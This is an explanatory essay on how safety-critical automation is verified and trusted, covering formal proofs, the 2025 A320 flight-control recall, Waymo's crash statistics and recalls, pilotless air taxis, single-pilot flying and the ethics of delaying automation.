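A formal mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, while testing covers only some. Engineers write the specification in a precise logical language, then prove that every possible run of the program satisfies it, using a tool that checks each step. This avoids the 3 billion hours of testing because it doesn't rely on a sample of runs.

Airbus has used such methods for more than 20 years. In 2003, the analysis tool Astrée proved that the A340's 132,000-line main flight-control program could never divide by zero, overflow a number or make similar errors. A tool like this would probably have found Ariane 5's overflow. A supplement to DO-178C lets developers use proofs in place of some tests.

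A proof shows only that the program meets its specification. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a shifting wind. Its right leg touched down nine seconds before its left, and the wheels slid over the water without spinning up. The A320's actual rule for raising the spoilers was close to the one in the example, so the computers kept the spoilers down and held back reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two of the 70 people aboard died. The investigators also criticised the crew's decisions.

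This situation is the second of the four tests above. The specification called for the spoilers to stay down, so the software would have passed, and a proof that it met the specification would have succeeded too. The engineers had considered spoilers opening in flight but had not thought enough about a landing on one leg of the gear on a wet runway. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C likewise depends throughout on the system's requirements being right, which a separate safety process has to establish. That process failed with MCAS, because relying on one sensor was part of the design.

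Artificial intelligence could greatly reduce the work of proving software correct. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, needed about 20 person-years to prove 8,700 lines of code correct in 2009, which is why most companies still rely on testing. In a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, language models wrote programs from specifications and proved them correct for 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for proof, and 27% in Lean, a stricter one. Most of the problems were short exercises, nothing like a flight-control system, but newer models are likely to do better.

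Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a small, well-understood checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow. That is unusually good for safety-critical work. But if the AI also wrote the specification, a person would have to notice what was missing from it, and experts can miss such gaps. The Warsaw rule looked reasonable to the experts who approved it. Making proofs easier to produce would remove many programming errors, and a larger share of the remaining risk would then come from the specification.

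### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air between Cancún and Newark when its nose dropped. The plane lost about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's account as copied by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, BEA, says the dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened as control switched between the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces.

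Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus warned airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the airframe. Airbus had introduced L104 to support an upgrade package called "Safety Beyond Standard". Earlier versions did not have the weakness, so airlines had to return to the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. Depending on the aircraft, mechanics either loaded the old software or swapped the computers, and Airbus allowed three working hours for this.

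European and American regulators required the change the same day. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the work, according to Airbus (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft on the American register needed it, at $255 in labour per aircraft. Inspecting and replacing contaminated engine parts, by contrast, has taken years.

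The cause is less certain than the remedy. In a press statement, Airbus (2025) attributed the event to "intense solar radiation" that could corrupt flight-control data. A high-energy particle can do this by striking a memory chip and changing a 0 to a 1. But two radiation experts quoted in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) found the word "intense" puzzling, because radiation at that altitude was normal that day. *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian space-weather centre STCE, reports that Airbus had ruled out every other explanation it tested in its simulator. STCE thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was a more likely cause than a particle from the Sun.

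The official directives are more cautious about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, does not mention radiation and calls the malfunction a "possible contributing factor". It also allows newer approved versions in place of L103+. The NTSB published its account while its inquiry was still open.

The recall is more worrying if a cosmic ray caused the incident than if a solar storm did, because cosmic rays strike aircraft all the time. On 11 November 2025, between the incident and the recall, a solar storm briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times the normal level. The Surrey experts say a storm in 1956 was 100 times more intense.

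Engineers could hardly have found this weakness by waiting for it to appear in tests. If the 6,000 aircraft each flew nine hours a day, they would take about 150 years to complete 3 billion hours, and no version of the software stays in service that long. An ordinary proof that the software is correct would not have helped either, because it assumes that the computer's memory keeps what the program put there. Engineers can test for flipped bits by corrupting the data on purpose. Either nobody corrupted the right data at the right moment, or the change in L104 seemed too small to need such a test.

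The recall also shows an advantage of identical copies, since one known-good version made thousands of aircraft safe again over a weekend.

### Systems that learn

Everything so far assumes that people wrote the program. In machine learning, developers show a program many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the examples. A pilotless airliner would probably need such software to recognise a truck on the runway from a camera image, because nobody can write down rules for what every truck looks like.

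DO-178C's methods mostly fail for learned systems. Developers can't trace a requirement to particular lines of code, because the behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. A neural network, the most common kind of learned system, does the same multiplications and additions for every image. One image can exercise almost every line, so full structural coverage shows almost nothing about whether the network behaves correctly. The training examples serve as much of the specification, so anything missing from them is missing from the specification too.

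Formal proof works on some small neural networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues applied a proof tool to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, related to TCAS. They proved some safety properties for every possible input and found inputs that violated others. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons and took in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A camera image has millions of values, and nobody has a formula for "truck" that a proof could use.

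European regulators are furthest along with rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed guidance on making machine-learning systems trustworthy, and the consultation closed in February 2026. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not ones that act without supervision. EASA planned a second proposal to apply it to particular parts of aviation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap describes principles and research, but not a way to get a system certified. It separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight, because a system that changes after approval is no longer the one the regulator checked.

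For now, a more promising approach is to surround the neural network with ordinary software. A simple program could reject any landing path that is too steep or too fast, whatever the network recommends, and engineers could prove that program correct. This works when a simple rule can recognise a dangerous answer. It is easy to write a rule that catches a steep descent, but hard to write one that catches a truck the network has missed on the runway.

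### Nobody verifies pilots either

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that regulators have never verified a pilot across every scenario. New first officers at American airlines generally need 1,500 flight hours. In Europe, they can start with around 200, much of it in simulators, and need 1,500 to become captains. By the zero-failure rule, 1,500 hours without a serious mistake would show only that a pilot's rate of serious mistakes is below one in 500 hours. Even a full career of 20,000 faultless hours would show only that it is below one in about 6,700.

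Regulators rely on repeated checks instead. Airline pilots go into a simulator every six to twelve months, depending on the country and their role, usually for several hours over a day or two. Examiners watch them handle an engine failure on takeoff, an approach on one engine, an abandoned landing, and a selection of other faults. A checking captain also occasionally watches them on an ordinary flight, and doctors examine them at least once a year.

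A simulator check tests one pilot on one day, and that pilot may do worse on another day or when tired. Software gives the same answer to the same inputs every time, and a test result applies to every copy of that version. Software testers also run thousands of cases, while an examiner has time for a few dozen. In these respects, regulators know more about the software than about the pilot.

Both kinds of test mostly cover failures that somebody has foreseen. Pilots usually know that an engine will fail in the simulator, whereas the Air France co-pilots had no warning and had never practised that kind of emergency at high altitude. Simulators can also be inaccurate. In 2019, Boeing acknowledged that its 737 MAX simulators had not correctly reproduced some flight conditions, including the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand, which was too great for the Ethiopian Airlines crew.

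Examiners can learn more from a small sample of a person's flying, though, than from a similar sample of a program's behavior. A pilot who can land in a 20-knot crosswind can land in a 19-knot one, because her skill changes gradually with conditions, like the strength of an alloy, rather than failing abruptly like a counter that overflows. Pilots also have a very long record. In 2024, according to the International Air Transport Association, airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights, or roughly one per 10 million hours. That rate covers every cause, and automation deserves part of the credit for it. It is still about 100 times the rate that the catastrophic failure target allows for a single kind of equipment failure, so pilots could not meet the standard that regulators set for software.

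The record of past flights applies to a new pilot in a way that it can't apply to new software, because pilots have similar strengths and make similar mistakes. An examiner doesn't need to check whether a new pilot can tell a truck from a shadow, or would think of landing early if passengers were bleeding, because nearly every adult can do these things. The developers of a pilotless airliner would have to specify each of these abilities, or train a system to have them, and then find a way to show that it does.

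## What has happened where operators were removed

No regulator has let an airline carry passengers without a pilot, but several have allowed metro trains, taxis and one small aircraft to run without an operator on board. Experience with these vehicles shows what people do when nobody is at the controls, and what goes wrong.

### Trains without drivers

Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. By 2018 the international public transport association UITP counted more than 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro line in 42 cities. Dubai's metro, which has run without drivers since it opened in 2009, carried about 275 million passengers in 2024. Paris removed the drivers from Line 1 in 2011 and 2012, and it is still one of the city's busiest lines. Many of its passengers had no convenient alternative, so their continued use of the line shows that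 they accepted driverless trains but not that they liked them.

In surveys, Londoners were more comfortable on driverless trains with staff on board. The city's Docklands Light Railway has worked that way since 1987. An attendant on each train closes the doors, checks tickets, and can drive from a panel at the front if the automation fails. Copenhagen and Paris normally run their driverless trains with no staff aboard, while control room staff watch by camera and talk to passengers over an intercom. These trains fill up too, so passengers seem to prefer an attendant but not require one.

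Collisions on driverless metros are rare and seem to have killed no passengers. In Osaka in 1993, a train ran past its last stop into the buffers and injured about 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire stopped the command to change direction from reaching a train's motors, so the train set off the wrong way and hit the end of the track. The operator put drivers back on the line for about three months. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a person driving an empty train by hand took it the wrong way and hit a driverless train, injuring more than 200 people.

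Drivers have caused deadlier accidents. In 1975 a London Underground driver, who faced the same risk as his passengers, ran his train into a dead-end tunnel at Moorgate, killing himself and 42 others. Nobody established why.

Metro engineers mostly avoided novel conditions instead of designing trains to handle them. They fenced off the track, put doors along many platform edges and gave the computers one route to follow, which engineers can't do on a city street. If something unexpected happens, the train can usually stop.

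### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now operates in 15 American cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows how many of its cars were in crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's estimate for human drivers in the same places.

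| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

American rules require Waymo to report any crash in which an airbag opens or someone claims an injury. The company estimates the human crash rate by dividing the crashes in police records from the areas where it operates by the miles people drive there, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

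Many people don't report crashes, so Waymo assumes that the police never hear about 32% of those with injuries. This adjustment raises the human rate by nearly half. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbags don't include this adjustment. The 95% reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone is based on very few cases, since Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

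*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) supports the main result with a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own result.

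IIHS found much smaller differences in some cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, although the Austin sample was small. Part of the gap between the two analyses may come from Waymo's weighting towards dense districts. Waymo's record is not evidence that its competitors are safe. IIHS points out that other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

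Both analyses compare Waymo with the average driver, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo acknowledges it lacks the data to compare its cars with sober drivers or professional taxi drivers. But drunk drivers are involved in roughly 30% of American road deaths, so leaving them out would probably not close a gap this large. A more serious limit is where the cars have driven. Analysts point out that Waymo uses only roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the cities in its data get hardly any snow.

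Even 271 million miles of driving would prove little by aviation's standards. At an average of 15 miles per hour, that is about 18 million hours, while showing that a system meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures takes about 3 billion hours without one. The distance is also too short to measure the risk of death precisely. American drivers are involved in crashes that kill about three people over the same distance, and chance could easily double or halve a number that small.

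### Closed lanes and school buses

Most of Waymo's recent trouble has come from situations where people change the normal rules of the road. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because their software could let them drive past such buses after slowing or stopping. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the new software had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the update in every affected car.

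Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses. Counts by American school bus drivers suggest that this happens more than 40 million times a school year, though nobody seems to have compared human drivers' rate with Waymo's on the same streets. But a fault in Waymo's software affects its whole fleet, and this one was evidently harder to fix than the company thought.

California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The state described two incidents (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In one, three of the cars entered lanes that were closed for construction near San Francisco. In the other, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site.

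Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reported that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted them in California. Ten days after the ban, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where a person directs traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, so it can't show whether the ban was an overreaction.

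During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that the staff fell behind because so many cars asked at once. A remote pilot supervising many aircraft could fall behind in the same way when a storm or radio failure affects many of them at once, and the aircraft couldn't stop and wait.

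The cars' fast reactions seem to help when the danger is simple. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before impact, the child's injuries were minor, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That last estimate comes from Waymo's own model, and a careful driver would arguably have been going slower outside a school. Waymo's cars generally handle ordinary driving much better than people do but still struggle with a traffic cone or a police officer's raised hand. These failures match what many people say they fear about automation, although so far they have done much less harm than ordinary human mistakes.

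### Does riding build trust?

People who have ridden in a robotaxi trust the technology far more than people who have not. The market research company J.D. Power (2024) found that 76% of riders were confident in fully self-driving vehicles, compared with 20% of people in the general population who had not ridden in one. Among people who had not ridden but lived in cities with robotaxis, 34% were confident.

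Riding may have made these people confident, or confident people may have been more willing to ride. An earlier J.D. Power study, from July 2023, asked riders how the trip had affected their trust. According to CBT News, 51% had high trust and kept it, 47% gained trust and 2% lost some. The study surveyed only 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco, some of whom had seen a robotaxi but not ridden in one. J.D. Power described the riders as early adopters of new technology.

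If about half of riders were already confident before riding, compared with 34% of non-riders in the same cities, then roughly 17 points of the 42-point gap would come from confident people choosing to ride, and the other 25 from the effect of riding. The two studies asked different questions in different years, and riders may misremember how they felt before the trip, so the split could easily be quite different. But self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since nearly half of riders say they gained trust.

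A better test would offer free rides to a random half of the volunteers and then survey everyone. Even that would mostly measure reactions to uneventful trips. Passengers would learn that the car drives smoothly and stops at red lights, but almost nothing about how it handles rare emergencies.

Knowing about automated vehicles seems to build less trust than riding in them. JD Power (2026) found that 58% of American consumers could correctly identify full automation, up from 43% in 2024, but that their confidence had not risen as much. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of the company got worse during 2026, while more of them were willing to consider using it. News about school buses could explain the worse impression. Expansion into new cities could explain the greater willingness, since people can only consider a taxi that operates where they live.

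MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed by the University of Southern California in spring 2026 had recently used a driverless ride service. Yet Waymo gave about 15 million rides in 2025 by its own count. A taxi company can do well with a small minority of willing customers because each trip needs only one. An airliner needs more than 100 on the same flight, and the most nervous member of a family may choose for everyone. Robotaxis could therefore succeed in a country where most people would refuse to board a pilotless airliner, without anyone being inconsistent.

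### The first pilotless air taxi

EHang's EH216-S, a Chinese aircraft with 16 propellers and two seats, is the nearest aviation has come to a robotaxi. Passengers have no controls, and staff in a centre on the ground monitor the flight. China's aviation authority approved the design in October 2023, the individual aircraft that December and mass production in April 2024. In March 2025 it certified two sightseeing companies, in Guangzhou and Hefei.

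In late 2025, both companies were still running trial flights and had not opened regular ticket sales to the public. The approved flights are short trips over a small area that begin and end at the same site. They don't require most of the work that airline pilots do, such as choosing another airport or flying around storms.

EHang has counted more than 40,000 test flights. If none had a serious failure, the zero-failure rule would show only that such failures happen on fewer than about one in 13,000 flights. EHang also changed the aircraft during development, so some flights tested earlier versions. The certificates show that a regulator will accept a pilotless aircraft for a narrow job, but the flights so far can't show that it is as safe as an airliner.

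People's trust in a new automated flying system varies with the stage of flight. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied two test pilots and three engineers over about 200 hours in a small aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. They compared each person's trust in the system with the trust the situation seemed to require, and expected the person to take over when their trust fell short. Trust slowly rose during the cruise, where the system flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot. During takeoff and landing, the pilot kept a hand over the switch that turned the system off.

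The pilots also preferred to do the roughest test manoeuvres by hand, although they knew the system could control them more finely. Wang and colleagues suggest that having control made the motion easier to bear. The evidence is weak because the five people rated their own trust afterwards from recordings, and several of the researchers worked for the company that built the system. Still, it suggests that a long record of smooth cruising would not by itself persuade people to trust an automated landing.

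### Automation that steps in at the last moment

Pilots have readily accepted some automation that takes control away from them. On 20 December 2025, Garmin's emergency landing system, Autoland, handled a real emergency from start to finish for the first time. A Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver lost cabin pressure with two pilots and no passengers aboard. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the pressure loss triggered Autoland. The system chose the airport, told controllers in a synthetic voice that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed safely.

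The pilots were not incapacitated. The aircraft's operator said they chose to leave the system on because of the mountains, the icy cloud and the risk that one of them might still pass out. The system was designed for passengers with no working pilot, but its first real users were two working pilots who judged it the safer option. They could have switched it off at any time, which a passenger in a pilotless aircraft could not do.

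The US Air Force has used an even faster system on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) constantly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that escape path is about to touch the ground, the system flies it and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn and dived faster than the speed of sound. The system began to pull up below 9,000 feet, and the aircraft levelled off with more than 4,000 feet to spare.

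According to Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, hitting the ground had caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilots' deaths. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving at least ten aircraft and their pilots.

Auto GCAS is acceptable to pilots because of its timing. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would turn off a system that interfered with their work by taking over whenever the ground was close. Auto GCAS takes over only when a pilot would be too late, because a computer can react faster than any human. Its designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions.

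The pilot therefore has to trust the system with very little. If it fails to act, she is no worse off than in an aircraft without it. If it acts when it shouldn't, she gets a few seconds of unwanted climbing and can override it. She doesn't need to trust it to choose a diversion airport or cope with novel conditions. Passengers on a pilotless airliner would have to trust the computer with everything, including situations its designers had not thought of.

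A system that acts automatically in an emergency isn't necessarily safe. Boeing's MCAS was meant only for rare conditions, but it acted on false readings, which was deadly near the ground. Engineers can rely on a computer's faster reactions only where a false alarm does little damage and the computer can reliably measure whether the danger is real.

### Drivers who stop watching

Partly automated cars reverse this arrangement: the computer drives while a person watches for its mistakes. Many new cars can steer and keep their distance on a freeway, but the driver must be ready to take over at any time. IIHS warns that this monotonous job wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In an earlier study, the institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers who drove such cars for a month. As drivers got used to a system that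 also steered, they became more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention.

Several people have died in crashes where the person supervising an automated system was apparently not paying attention. In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver. The NTSB found that he was probably playing a game on his phone. The same year, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee behind the wheel, whose job was to prevent such a crash, was watching a television programme on her phone. In 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot that had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part.

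People can say they distrust self-driving cars and still trust one too much after a few weeks without incident. Surveys can't detect this because they mostly ask people about vehicles they have never used. The record also undermines the common reassurance that a human will be there to take over. The Uber employee looked away from the road even though she was sitting in the car and shared some of the risk.

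Airline pilots have more training than these drivers, fly with a colleague who is also watching, and usually have more time before a mistake becomes fatal. But the European pilots who reported microsleeps in 2026 have the same problem.

### One pilot on long flights

On flights too long for two people to stay awake, airlines carry three or four pilots, who take turns resting while two fly. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that two could cover many of these flights. The Air Current notes that advocates of smaller airline crews aim only to match today's safety while cutting costs and easing pilot shortages. Boeing's Mike Sinnett explained why this is hard in 2017, saying that carmakers had to do better than 40,000 road deaths a year, but "we have to be as good as zero". FedEx and the helicopter maker Sikorsky have tested one-pilot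 flying on a modified cargo aircraft, which avoids the question of passenger acceptance.

In their EASA study of this proposal, Rutten and colleagues used simulators to examine the lone pilot's workload, how sleepy pilots became, how well they performed after waking, and what happened when one fell ill. Too little work can be as dangerous as too much, because a bored pilot alone in a dark cockpit becomes drowsy. Even a trip to the toilet would leave nobody at the controls unless the other pilot woke up.

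Having a second pilot cuts the risk of a crash from pilot incapacitation about a hundredfold, according to a calculation that aviation doctors use. They have traditionally allowed an airline pilot to fly if the chance of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1% a year, or about one in a million per hour. Takeoff, landing and the minutes around them make up about a tenth of flying time, so an incapacitation happens in that period about once in 10 million hours. In simulator trials, the other pilot failed to take over safely in about one case in 100, which reduces the risk to one crash in a billion hours, the same as the target for catastrophic failures.

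When one pilot is asleep, the calculation has to cover the cruise too. If the pilot on duty becomes incapacitated about once in a million hours, the sleeping pilot would have to rescue the flight in 999 of 1,000 cases to keep the added risk to one in a billion per hour. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. Researchers can properly surprise each crew only once, so they would need about 3,000 crews, far more than any simulator study has used.

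The study therefore could not have shown equal safety even if every crew had coped well. A system like Autoland could reduce the problem by landing the aircraft when nobody responds, but manufacturers had not supplied the details needed to test that.

Pilots in the United States flew certain Cessna Citation jets alone for many years. The FAA ended the practice in September 2026, citing "widespread noncompliance" with the training rules that had allowed it (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The decision affects roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500*).

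This is one of the few cases in which a regulator replaced a pilot with a training requirement and checked the result decades later. Airlines are supervised much more closely than business jets and might do better. But an inspector has to audit records to find out whether the training happened, while anyone can see whether a second pilot is in the seat.

### The unions' campaign

In December 2026, ITF, a federation of transport unions, brought cabin crew, ground staff, controllers and engineers into Safety Starts With 2, a campaign that pilots' unions had started. "One pilot means no backup," says Sara Nelson, who leads an American flight attendants' union, in ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The campaign's members also want to protect their jobs, as ITF says on its campaign page: "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower."

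Unions would probably oppose smaller crews even if they were safe, so their opposition is weak evidence that one-pilot flying is dangerous. But EASA's study, whose sponsor had no pilots' jobs to protect, found the same gaps in cross-checking and in dealing with a sick pilot. The manufacturers and airlines that support smaller crews also stand to gain from them.

ITF also raises a problem that a simulator study would miss. First officers become captains after years of flying beside one. If airlines removed one of the two pilots, later captains would have less experience of watching someone else deal with trouble, and the effect might not appear in accident records until long after the airlines had started saving money.

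## Whether preferring a human pilot is justified

A passenger who wants a pilot aboard may believe that a pilot makes the flight safer, or may think it wrong to fly people with nobody at the controls, however safe the aircraft is. Critics of both positions argue that the preference could lead to more deaths by keeping safer vehicles out of service.

### What waiting costs

Researchers have studied the effects of delaying automation most fully for cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that projects American road deaths in 500 scenarios, which differ in how fast people replace their cars, how much they drive and how quickly driverless cars improve. In one scenario, people can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are only 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become 90% safer by 2035 and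 save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

In the model, early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, because the early cars have 20 more years to spread and because Kalra and Groves assume that the cars improve by driving on real roads. But the model also assumes that the first cars are safer than the average driver, and in 2017 there was no accepted way to check this. Researchers have since made some progress by comparing Waymo's crashes with police records. Kalra also warned that one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry, and thought the best time for release was probably somewhere between the early and late releases. Her husband ran a company developing self-driving vehicles at the time, though RAND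 says this did not influence the work.

The philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) reach a stronger conclusion in *When human beings are like drunk robots*. They argue that selling driverless cars is wrong while human drivers are safer. Once the cars are safer for other people on the road, driving by hand becomes wrong, and the law should eventually forbid it. Their reason is that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others. Sparrow and Howard expect this change to come through lawsuits, in which people injured by human drivers sue them for taking the wheel of a car that would have driven more safely.

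A car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers, because a small number of young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes. Someone who only counts deaths would release such a car at once, but someone who thinks each person has a claim not to be sacrificed for others would hesitate, since careful drivers would face a higher risk so that reckless ones killed fewer people. Sparrow and Howard favour release, partly because they expect engineers to quickly make cars that are as safe as the best drivers.

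### Lives saved and lost in the air

The same reasoning gives a smaller answer for airliners. Suppose, for illustration, that airlines make 40 million flights a year and have one fatal accident per 8 million flights, or five a year. Suppose also that pilotless aircraft would halve that rate, and that public reluctance delays them by ten years. The delay would result in 25 more fatal accidents, or 2.5 a year. Replacing the fleet gradually would not change this total, because the delay would push back every stage of the changeover by ten years.

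IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports an average of six fatal accidents and 198 deaths aboard per year between 2021 and 2025, or 33 deaths per accident. The number per accident is low because many of these aircraft were small or carried cargo, and because people often survive. At 33 deaths each, the 25 accidents would kill about 825 people. That is a serious loss, but American roads killed as many people in about eight days in 2016, and waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in RAND's comparison.

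The real accident rate is one per 5.6 million flights, somewhat worse than in the illustration, which would raise the 25 accidents to 36. But a decade earlier it was one per 3.5 million. Airlines cut the rate by more than a third with two pilots in the cockpit, and if they keep cutting it, there will be fewer accidents left for automation to prevent.

The answer also depends on whether the promised halving is real. The table compares ten years in which every flight is pilotless with ten years of crewed flights, which would have 50 fatal accidents.

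| What pilotless aircraft turn out to do | Fatal accidents in ten years | Compared with crewed flights |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the rate | 25 | 25 fewer |
| Leave it unchanged | 50 | No difference |
| Triple it | 150 | 100 more |
| 80% chance of halving it, 20% chance of tripling it | 50 on average | No difference on average |

A one-in-five chance that the manufacturers are badly wrong is therefore enough to cancel the whole expected benefit. They could not rule out such an error in advance with test flights. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the fatal accident rate was below one in 16 million flights would take 48 million flights without a fatal accident, more than the world's airlines make in a year.

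Supporters of automation can reasonably reply that pilotless flights should start on a small scale. If pilotless aircraft made 2 million flights a year for four years and were three times as dangerous as crewed ones, they would have about three fatal accidents where crewed aircraft would have had one. Regulators would have an 80% chance of seeing at least two accidents, compared with 9% if the aircraft had halved the rate. The trial would cause about two extra accidents, while switching every flight to aircraft that dangerous would cause ten extra a year. Uncertainty about their safety is therefore a reason to run a limited trial rather than never start.

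A fault that affects a whole fleet at once is harder to deal with. Sparrow and Howard point out that all vehicles running the same software effectively have the same driver. One captain's mistake doesn't cause other captains to repeat it, but a solar storm or a software error triggered by a date or counter could affect thousands of aircraft in the same hour. False satellite signals could too, and IATA reports that cases of GPS spoofing rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. If a single fault brought down ten airliners with 150 people aboard each, it would kill 1,500 people, equal to about 18 years of the lives saved in the illustration. A small trial might never reveal such a fault. Crewed airliners share software too, so only the extra risk from having no pilot to step in counts against pilotless ones.

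Some people would accept a slightly higher average number of deaths to avoid a disaster such as losing ten airliners in a day. The philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why this need not be irrational. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die, because luck evens out over so many crashes. But suppose the choice is between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), yet nobody can know which will kill fewer people this time. A regulator who uses expected deaths to make many small decisions can still rely on luck to even out, but such a disaster is too large and too rare for that.

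The argument against delaying pilotless aircraft is stronger for small aircraft, which have a worse accident record. But The Air Current notes that pilotless air taxis would need new low-level routes and procedures, which would also make piloted aircraft safer. The fair comparison is with piloted aircraft that use the same new routes, and today's accident record doesn't cover those flights.

### Someone to answer for the flight

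Passengers may want a person to be accountable for their safety. A captain has the final say over the flight and can lose her licence or go to prison if she is reckless, while a computer can't be punished and has no reputation to protect.

Companies can stand trial, however. The Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France over Flight 447 and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The verdict came 17 years after the crash and overturned a 2023 acquittal, and both companies said they would appeal. In September 2026, another Paris court fined the airline Swiftair the same amount over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026). In each case, the fines come to just under €2,000 per person killed.

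These punishments are slow and small, but families may care as much about an official account of who was at fault. Danièle Lamy, whose son died on Flight 447, said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots. But IATA found that investigators had completed only 63% of the accident reports due from 2019 to 2023 in line with international rules.

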